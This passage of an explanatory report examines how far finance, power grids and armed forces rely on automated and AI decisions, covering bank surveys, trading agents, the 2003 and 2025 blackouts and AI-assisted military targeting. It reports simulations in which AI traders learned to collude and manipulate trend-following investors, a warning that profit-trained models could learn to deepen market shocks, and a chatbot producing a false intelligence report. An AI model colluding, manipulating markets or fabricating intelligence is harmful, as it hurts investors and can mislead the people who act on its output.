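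Materiality is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters. Firms in the 2024 survey were told to consider quantities such as the number of customers affected, as well as the system's importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency, but two banks could still rate the same product differently. Even so, the suppliers' share rose by 18 percentage points among the most important systems and by only 6 overall, so firms were not confining bought AI to minor jobs. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, is a likely reason for the rise. It accounted for 56% of AI systems reported in 2026, and few banks could afford to build a leading model themselves.

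Firms often know little about the systems they buy. According to 凤凰网, only 24% said they deeply understood their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms already reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34% reported a complete understanding. Firms attributed the gaps largely to their use of third-party models. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents in the 2026 survey named limited transparency as a major constraint on using such systems.

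A bank in this position may struggle with diagnosis, the second step of an intervention. If its loan model starts rejecting sound applicants, the bank may see rejections rise but be unable to tell whether the applicants have changed or the supplier has altered the model. The German banks that stopped PayPal payments in 2025 faced a similar difficulty because they could not inspect the failed filter, which was not their own.

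Suppliers also connect firms that otherwise have little to do with each other. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In the 2024 survey, the top three cloud providers made up 73% of all the providers that firms named. The two measures are worded differently, so the six-point gap may mean little, but both show high concentration. Counting relationships also ignores their size, so a bank that rents a little storage from one of the three counts the same as a bank that could not open its branches without them.

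The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warns that AI is deepening the links between firms through common technologies and providers, and that these shared dependencies endanger the whole financial system because they can make a disruption worse. Limiting agents' autonomy would not help much. If a hundred banks use the same model only for advice, and a faulty update makes it underestimate the risk of a loan, staff at every bank will approve loans based on the same bad advice, and checking with another bank would only reassure them.

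### More checks before launch than after it

A system that works when a bank approves it can get worse as customers, criminals or the supplier's software change, so banks need controls that keep running after launch as well as controls before it. In the survey, controls before launch were much more common. Of the firms that completed the full version, 94% had firmwide policies, principles or standards for AI, which set the terms on which a system goes into use. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, about half reported periodic reviews, and leakage testing was no more common.

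In the earlier survey, from 2024, 88% of firms using AI named accuracy and related measures as ways to monitor whether their models worked. But a firm can choose a good measure and calculate it only once, before launch. The two surveys also used different questions, so the more encouraging 2024 figure does not show that monitoring has since declined.

Writing a policy takes much less work than running a monitoring programme, which probably explains a good part of the gap. Monitoring matters most for systems that banks buy, because the supplier can change the model without the bank doing anything.

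### What other surveys add

The British results come from a single country with active regulators. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026 by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), draws on 628 financial institutions, AI suppliers and regulatory authorities across 151 jurisdictions, and describes an industry in mid-transition. The mix of respondents makes it useful for comparing points of view, but a percentage of all 628 would be hard to interpret because regulators and companies that sell AI answer from very different positions.

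Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of what appears to be the same survey, reports that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. The law firm thinks these 21% are probably mostly young technology companies. Their products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in, so that clients can trust them with more autonomy in narrow, repetitive tasks. Large banks may therefore get agents in products they buy before they decide to build their own.

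CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of the difference could come from what "autonomy" means. In the British survey, between 46% and 70% of firms had an agent that could do more than recommend, depending on how far the answers for the three higher steps overlapped. If the Alliance counted any agent that can act at all, the two surveys agree fairly well.

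Estimates of AI use also depend on which firms are surveyed. A British government survey from early 2025, cited in the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, whereas the regulators' 2024 survey had found 75% a few months earlier. Across the economy, large firms were more than twice as likely to use AI as small ones. The government survey included many small businesses, while 50 of the regulators' 118 respondents were British banks. The regulators' sample is more relevant to financial stability, because a failure at a large bank does far more harm than a failure at a small broker.

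### Trading was automated long before agents

These surveys cover only AI, so they all understate how much of finance runs without human approval. Trading programs that follow fixed rules have executed orders on their own for decades.

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to sell a million shares. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so a program splits the sale into 2,000 small orders and spreads them over the day, for example by never exceeding a tenth of the shares being traded. Many of the buyers are also programs. Market makers, firms that earn money by always offering both to buy and to sell, use software that adjusts their prices many times a second. People choose the strategy, set the limits in advance and watch the totals, but nobody approves the individual orders, so people are on the loop at best.

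A firm whose software sends millions of orders can therefore truthfully say that it lets no AI agent trade. Similarly, at the large firms that do not let AI decide trades, people choose the investments or write the strategies that determine them, but a person does not necessarily handle each order.

Programs send most of the orders in large share markets, but estimates of the share of "algorithmic trading" depend heavily on whether they count orders or investment decisions. In the pension fund's sale, a program sent all 2,000 orders but a person made the single decision to sell, so the sale is entirely automated by the first measure and entirely human by the second. When a market maker's software trades with another firm's software, the trade is automated by both measures. An estimate that combines the two cases measures how much people have delegated the execution of trades. It is a poor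 guide to how much they have delegated the choice of what to buy and sell, which AI agents might take over next.

Fixed rules can also do serious damage, as they did in the Flash Crash of 2010 and at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. Agents would widen the range of information that can set off a trade. A conventional program reacts to the prices and quantities its designer chose, whereas an agent built on a language model can also react to a news story, a speech or a rumour.

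### How agents could deepen a fall in prices

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined this in its November 2026 assessment. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considered what might happen if many agents responded to similar information or interacted across institutions. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, warned in a speech the same month that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the readiness of others to trade without a large change in price. Together with the *Financial Stability Report*'s account of funds that invest borrowed money, these warnings suggest the following sequence.

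1. Bad news arrives, such as weak demand at a sale of government bonds. Many funds use agents built on the same few models, and the agents interpret the news in the same way.
2. The agents sell at almost the same moment. Each sale is sensible for the fund that makes it.
3. Market makers face a rush of sellers and few buyers. They lower their prices or withdraw, so that every further sale moves the price more.
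4. The fall reaches funds that invested with borrowed money. Their lenders ask for more security, and the funds have to sell bonds to provide it.
5. The agents treat the lower price as more bad news, and the sequence starts again.

The more agents react alike, the further bad news can lower a price. Suppose that bad news lowers a price by 2%, and that every fall of 1% causes sales that lower the price by a further *k*%. The total fall is then 2% × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …), which equals 2% / (1 − *k*) if *k* is less than 1. If all the agents sell together and *k* is 0.8, the price falls by 10%. If only a quarter of them sell and the rest do nothing, *k* is 0.2 and the price falls by 2.5%. If *k* reaches 1, perhaps because the market makers have left, the price keeps falling until new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading.

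Real markets are less regular than this, because low prices attract buyers. The formula does not include speed, so slow human sellers with the same *k* would produce the same total fall. In real markets speed matters, because buyers need time to notice a bargain and raise the money for it. Other investors have that time if prices fall over three days, but in a three-minute fall only those whose software is already running can buy, and the fall may be over before a supervisor has finished diagnosing the first alert.

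The committee also pointed out that such harm could arise even if each system worked as intended. This makes intervention much harder than with a broken payment filter. A person supervising one fund's agent sees nothing wrong when it sells after bad news, because that is what the fund wants. Stopping the agent would leave the fund holding bonds while everyone else sells. Only someone who can observe all the funds at once, such as an exchange or a central bank, can see the harm, and they do not control any of the agents.

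If customers let AI agents manage their savings, a rumour about one bank might prompt thousands of withdrawals at once, with no queue outside a branch to alert managers. Business Quarter reports the committee's concern that widespread use of agents could make both deposits and investments move faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. Some institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, and the FCA has published its expectations for firms that build or use agents.

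The other danger in Hall's speech is collusion, which does not require a shared reaction to news. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research, linked to the economists Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow trends. These investors buy because a price has risen, so speculators who push it up together can sell to them at the peak. 凤凰网 adds that the programs in the simulation did not communicate, but gradually arrived at manipulation by responding to one another's trades.

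Hall had described a related possibility in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), an earlier speech about AI and financial stability. *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (Milliken, 2024) reported that Hall thought a neural network could learn the value of making an outside shock worse. If a program's training rewards profit, and it earns more when its own sales deepen a fall in prices, training will reinforce that behaviour even if nobody intends it.

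### What is observed and what is modelled

Investors have already produced parts of this sequence without AI agents. The *Financial Stability Report* notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies. Market intelligence suggested that their sales had contributed to the rise in French government borrowing costs in 2026. The effects on other markets were limited, and the British government bond market worked well. This is evidence that similar strategies and borrowed money can amplify a fall in prices, but also that the amplification often stops.

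There is no comparable case for agents built on language models. The Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that their use in functions important to the whole system was still limited. A year earlier, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, though he named herding as a possible systemic risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The warnings concern what could happen if firms give agents more authority, and they are consistent with a survey in which at most 9% of firms expect agents to execute trades within a year.

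It is also uncertain whether agents would herd more than people do. Agents that share a model may make the same mistakes, but they don't risk losing a job by trading against the crowd, and they could be told to buy when prices fall too far. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) quotes Breeden's warning that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts.

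Central banks are now using simulations to study how AI traders might affect markets. *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, places agents built on language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare them with agents that follow simple rules, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, and test whether they amplify a fall under stress. The comparison is the most useful part of the design because it can separate the effects of language models from those of automated trading in general. A simulation cannot settle how large the effect would be in a real market, which also depends on how much funds have borrowed, how many use the same supplier, and how quickly investors with available cash decide to buy.

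## How much of the power grid runs without human decisions?

Machines have made the fastest decisions in power grids for decades. They disconnect faulty lines and hold the frequency steady using settings that engineers chose in advance, without anyone approving each action. People still make many of the slower decisions, such as when to take a line out of service for repair. So far, AI has mainly supplied forecasts and advice for these slower decisions. As with share trading, a single percentage for how much is automated would mean little, because machines take almost all the individual actions within limits that people set.

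### Four time scales

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants must produce what customers use from moment to moment. Balancing supply and demand and protecting the equipment involve tasks with very different deadlines.

| Time available | Task | What decides | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Disconnecting a short circuit | Protective relays | Choose the settings beforehand |
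| Seconds | Holding the frequency steady | Controllers at the plants and a central program | Watch, and switch to a backup |
| Minutes | Adjusting plants and relieving overloaded lines | Software and operators together | Change the software's instructions, or disconnect customers |
| Hours to days | Forecasting demand, scheduling plants and repairs | Planners, with software | Make or approve the plan |

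A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a switch, called a circuit breaker, when the readings look like a short circuit. The current in a North American grid completes 60 cycles a second, and a relay can recognise a fault within a few cycles. A person needs about a quarter of a second, or 15 cycles, just to press a button after seeing a light, and by then the fault could have wrecked equipment.

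Frequency control works on a timescale of seconds. When customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. Controllers at the plants respond at once, and a central program called automatic generation control then adjusts the output of selected plants. To do this by hand, a person would have to recalculate the corrections for many plants every few seconds, all day.

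Operators can influence how the grid runs over a period of minutes. In many regions, software calculates the cheapest safe mix of plants and sends out instructions, which operators can change. Operators also prepare for the next failure, since the grid should be able to lose any one line or plant without overloading the rest. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that operators had 30 minutes to restore this margin after losing it. Cutting scheduled power sales usually took 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, so in an emergency operators had to change the plants' output or disconnect some customers (load shedding).

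Nuclear plants also divide the work between automatic systems and people. A protection system shuts the reactor down when a reading crosses a fixed limit, while licensed operators handle start-up, changes in output and much of what follows a shutdown. The automatic shutdown protects the plant, but it may disconnect a large source of power when the grid is already short.

### Ohio, 2003: an hour and a half without alarms

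On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon from computer records and recorded phone calls.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls, and no more alarms reach the control room |
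| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy's operators have no record of it |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms stay frozen |
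| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects, and the failure starts to spread far beyond Ohio |

The alarm program had stuck on a single event while new data piled up behind it. Most of the control system still worked and was still collecting valid measurements. If the operators had known that the alarms were dead, they could have checked the grid by going through their screens one at a time. But nothing warned them, because the company had not set up an alarm for the failure of the alarm system. They took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. (One operator's log has an entry about lost alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not establish when the operator wrote it.)

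The operators then took the lack of alarms as a reason to dismiss accurate warnings. When AEP called again at 15:19, FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings, and warned at 15:46 that the plant was close to disconnecting. Even after the operators began to suspect trouble, they thought it was on someone else's network. The computer staff had known about the failed servers since 14:41 but did not tell the control room, and the operators rarely told each other what they had heard.

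Once both groups understood the problem, they considered restarting the whole control system. This might have brought the alarms back, but it would have left the operators with even less information during the restart. They decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state. A complete restart early the next morning did fix the alarms.

The same server failures also stopped FirstEnergy's automatic generation control for two periods totalling about 27 minutes, with no apparent effect on the blackout. FirstEnergy could therefore manage for a while without the software that adjusted its power plants, but not without the software that alerted operators to problems. A measure of dependence that counted only automated actions would have missed this reliance on alerts.

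An hour passed between the loss of the first major line and the loss of Sammis-Star. The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed would have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. Operators might not have managed this even if they had understood the situation. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding in the area and few switches for disconnecting customers remotely, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies.

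A relay carried out the final step automatically. Relays of this kind divide voltage by current to get the apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result suggests a fault. Sammis-Star was carrying about 120% of its rated current, and the voltage at one end had fallen to 90.8% of normal. The apparent impedance was therefore 0.908 / 1.2, or about 76% of its value at normal voltage and rated current. The relay treated this heavy load as a short circuit and disconnected a line that had no fault, when the grid badly needed it and before anyone could have stopped it.

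*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that set reliability standards for North American grids, attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines. It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. This is a fair correction, since all three lines that touched trees were carrying less than their emergency limits and failed because of the trees. But the software still mattered, because the silent alarms largely explain why nobody responded for so long.

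### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a collapse in under 90 seconds

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Digital Substation, a trade website, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. A 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its findings in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, this was the first time a cascade of rising voltage and disconnecting generators had blacked out part of the continental European grid.

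Reactive power helps explain the cascade. It is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment. It does no useful work, but a surplus of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines add to the surplus. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it.

In the half-hour before the collapse, power twice swung back and forth across the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These measures worked but also raised the voltage. It stayed within the permitted range until 12:32, when it began to climb quickly.

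At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW across several provinces over the next two seconds. Spain had lost 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

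Each plant disconnected to protect its own equipment, much as each fund in a falling bond market sells to protect its own money. Some disconnected at voltages where the rules required them to stay connected. The rules also left little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts and some plants had to stay connected only up to that same level.

Many wind and solar plants also made the voltage swings worse because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. A plant that absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

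People could do very little once the voltage began to climb. Spanish operators switch shunt reactors by hand, and had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. They disconnected customers, which does not correct high voltage.

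The panel traced this blackout to a combination of poor voltage control, badly chosen protection settings and inadequate rules, not to AI. If anything, one part of the grid had too little automation. The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, which would delegate more to machines but probably give people more control over the outcome. The recommendation fits Bainbridge's advice on failures that develop within seconds.

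People still had a chance to prevent the blackout. In a presentation at Cambridge, Bialek (2026) stressed that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. According to Power Magazine, the voltage had been growing more variable since about 9:00 that morning. Only ten conventional plants, few of them in the south, were providing continuously adjusting voltage support, and plants that failed to deliver the required support paid no penalty. Operators could have scheduled more support the day before, and regulators could have changed the rules years earlier. Since the blackout, the Spanish grid operator has begun authorising renewable plants to help control the voltage.

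Restoring the supply took much longer than losing it, and parts of Spain were without power for 16 hours. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power plants failed, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some local network companies and power plants also lost voice communications, which made the work harder to coordinate.

### Where AI comes in

Kroposki (2025) notes in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that energy companies have used some form of AI for decades and that language models are the new part. The systems now in use or on offer differ greatly in how much they can do without a person.

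Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning on the grid. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a way to make forecasts more accurate and reliable. Planners who rely on a forecast that is too low may have too few power plants ready. The risk is greatest in unusual weather, because the model has few similar days to learn from. According to Kroposki, demand in Texas reached 69 GW during the record cold of February 2021, compared with 57 GW at a typical winter peak and 67 GW at an extreme one.

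In maintenance, software is trained to recognise early signs of machine failure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies in seven countries, gives a fictional example in which the software warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. Staff would then have weeks to inspect the machine themselves, which makes this one of the easier uses of AI to supervise.

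It is harder to tell how much control rooms rely on automated advice. ERCOT describes what machine learning can offer its operators, including recommendations at critical moments, but this is not evidence that they rely on it. *Control Room of the Future*, from the American national laboratory NREL, describes an AI assistant for operators that the laboratory is developing on a simulator of the western North American grid. The assistant is a research project, and no real grid depends on it.

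In 2003 the regional coordinator's software listed several hundred possible overloads at around 15:00, far too many for anyone to examine properly. An assistant that picked out the five most urgent would be valuable to control room operators. But if it left out the sixth without telling them, they would have little reason to look for it, and would be in a position similar to FirstEnergy's.

Trading software for grid batteries can be hard to classify as either advice or control. A battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. If software places the bids and the battery follows the resulting trades, the software also decides when the battery runs, even if the owner thinks of it as a trading tool. One battery has little effect, but many batteries with similar software could respond to the same price at the same moment, as trading agents might in a bond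 market.

The evidence is weakest for AI that directly controls equipment. CISA notes that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies or balancing loads. It places language models mainly in companies' business networks, away from the machinery. But its list of AI uses mixes established and potential ones, so it doesn't show how common any of them is. Suppliers are also increasingly building AI into the equipment they sell, so a power company could acquire it without intending to.

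In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that electric grids and other industrial operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control of physical processes, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells the kind of security monitoring for industrial systems that the article recommends. He may well be right, since his company works with such operators, but he doesn't give figures for how many have made this change or explain what the AI may do without approval. He also doesn't specify what "exploring" involves, which could be anything from discussing AI agents to testing them.

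None of these accounts gives the share of power companies that use AI for a particular task, or the share that let it act on its own. The Bank of England's survey allows a rough estimate for British finance. For energy, the available evidence indicates only that AI is used much more widely for forecasting and maintenance than for direct control.

### Keeping the ability to run without AI

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a danger that the AI has missed. They advise companies to train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also advise companies to set performance thresholds below which a process reverts to a system without AI, and to ensure that it can revert to either conventional automation or manual control. Companies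 are also advised to negotiate the right to switch off AI features in equipment they buy.

The strongest warning in the guidance is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. It also advises companies to limit active control by any kind of AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

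This advice makes sense for tasks that take minutes or longer. A relay acts too fast for a person to approve its action, so human approval cannot be the safeguard. If a company put a learned model in charge of such a task, the fallback would have to be another automatic device with fixed settings. The guidance accepts conventional automation as a fallback, but its emphasis on manual skills could lead managers to believe that those skills also protect the fastest tasks. Manual skills matter most for slower work such as restoring supply, as Ukrainian crews showed after the 2015 attack on their grid.

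A fallback also helps only if someone knows when to use it. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had other ways to track the state of their grid but did not use them because they thought the alarms were working. The agencies recommend continuous monitoring of AI systems and clear thresholds for safe behaviour, which would address this problem if companies also checked that the monitoring itself was working.

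The guidance is voluntary, so a power company can endorse it and never practise running a plant without AI. The European panel was more specific about restoring power. It recommended mandatory, realistic tests, at least every three years, of whether power plants can restart without outside power, but it has no authority to impose them.

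## How far do armed forces rely on AI in intelligence and targeting?

The American military now uses AI in most of the steps from collecting information about an enemy to checking the damage after an attack. People still order the strikes that this software helps to plan. They have a smaller role in some defensive weapons, which must react within seconds and so have for decades been able to select a target and fire under fixed rules. Armed forces publish little about either kind of system, and much of the evidence comes from what unnamed officials have told journalists.

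### From sensor data to strike

The best-known planning system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a project that began in 2017. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson described how the project expanded from classifying objects in drone footage to providing a shared digital map of the battlefield. The system's functions now cover almost the whole targeting chain, according to Defense One (2026) and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

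| Link in the chain | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Puts feeds from satellites, drones, radar and written intelligence on one map | Supply and direct the sources |
| Detecting objects | Marks possible targets in live video with a yellow box | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Proposing a target | Cross-references intelligence databases and suggests sites | Judge whether the site is a lawful military target |
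| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the options by time to strike, distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Ordering the strike | Carries the order | Decide |
| Assessing damage | Helps compare the result with the plan | Judge whether to strike again |

The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model, Claude, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

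Maven recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. A weapon that selects its own targets can attack something no person has chosen. The difference matters legally and politically, but it is smaller in practice if the person accepts nearly every recommendation.

CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users. The estimate starts from the 20,000 users reported in May 2025 and assumes that the number kept doubling every six months, as Palantir claims. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, says that Maven was used in almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

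These figures measure use, but exercises in 2023 and 2024 give a better indication of dependence. In them, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to CSIS, the older cell had more than 2,000 people and the new one about 20. If the software failed in a war, those 20 could not do the work of 2,000 by hand, so the corps would have to strike far fewer targets or find many more people.

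### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, O'Connor (2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The average pace was about one target every 86 seconds.

Reviewers could have had more than 86 seconds for each target, because several teams can work at once. If *n* teams work through *N* targets in *T* seconds, they can spend *nT*/*N* seconds on each. Preparing targets in advance also leaves fewer to check on the day. The examples below use made-up numbers of teams and assume that they work around the clock.

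| Arrangement | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| One team checks all 1,000 targets on the day | 86 seconds |
| 20 teams share all 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| 20 teams share 100 new targets, with the other 900 ready beforehand | 4.8 hours |

For fixed targets such as bases, the last row is probably closest to normal practice. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites reports that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat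 who studies military technology, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small".

The smaller teams are a reason to take that concern seriously. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in an interview cited by CSIS that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, a cell of 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts, and a cell of 20 could do at most a third as much, even if the software collected all the data. This comparison is very rough, since Cukor was probably not describing that cell and its members had many jobs. Still, automating data collection does not guarantee more time for judgement, because an organisation can use the saved labour to cut staff or add targets.

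Even if analysts spent hours assessing a target in advance and reached the right conclusion, their work is a poor safeguard if the site has since changed.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts are higher, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

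The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) recounts a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. At least some analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that traced the failure to an analyst's note that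 others missed and to systems that did not exchange data.

In Albergotti's March article, by contrast, sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists for the Minab strike. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been a fixed target that people selected in advance. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

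In both accounts, the original error was human, because people left the database out of date. The accounts differ on whether Maven and the pace of the campaign made the error harder to catch. Bloomberg's deserves more weight because its sources knew the inquiry's findings, while Albergotti's were largely describing normal procedure, but both could be partly right. A reviewer who sees a neatly presented target and a ranked list of weapons has no obvious reason to suspect that the record behind them is years old. As in the Ohio control room in 2003, some people had the right information, but it did not change what the main system showed.

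Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Neither statement rules out the failure Bloomberg described. Maven could have worked as designed and still have passed a wrong record to someone with too little time to question it.

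The Pentagon had released no findings by late November 2026, almost nine months after the school strike. Yet an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

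The same article describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. The public information may be the most valuable addition, because it can contradict a military database, whereas a second check that used only the same database would repeat its errors. Maven still cannot correct the database, so a person has to act on each warning. If most of the warnings turn out to be false, people may start to ignore them.

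### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026 a false intelligence report circulated in the American military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an article for CNN, and Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) gives further details from their reporting. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

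According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces part of the CNN article, officials looked into the report more closely only just before the planned operation, when armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. They then learned that AI had helped to produce the report and that the chatbot was wrong. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

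*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that CNN's account does not explain how officials discovered the error. This is the most important gap in the story. If the military examines the sources of every report before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, though dangerously late. But the next false report might get through if officials caught this one only because an officer happened to be suspicious. The case also does not show how many other false reports nobody caught. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

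Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. That may describe the analyst, although it isn't clear that he or she had any contrary evidence. It is a weaker description of the officers who planned the boarding, who apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved and trusted a familiar kind of document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Adding a line to the report to say that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have taken almost no effort and might have prompted someone to check it days earlier.

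### Lavender

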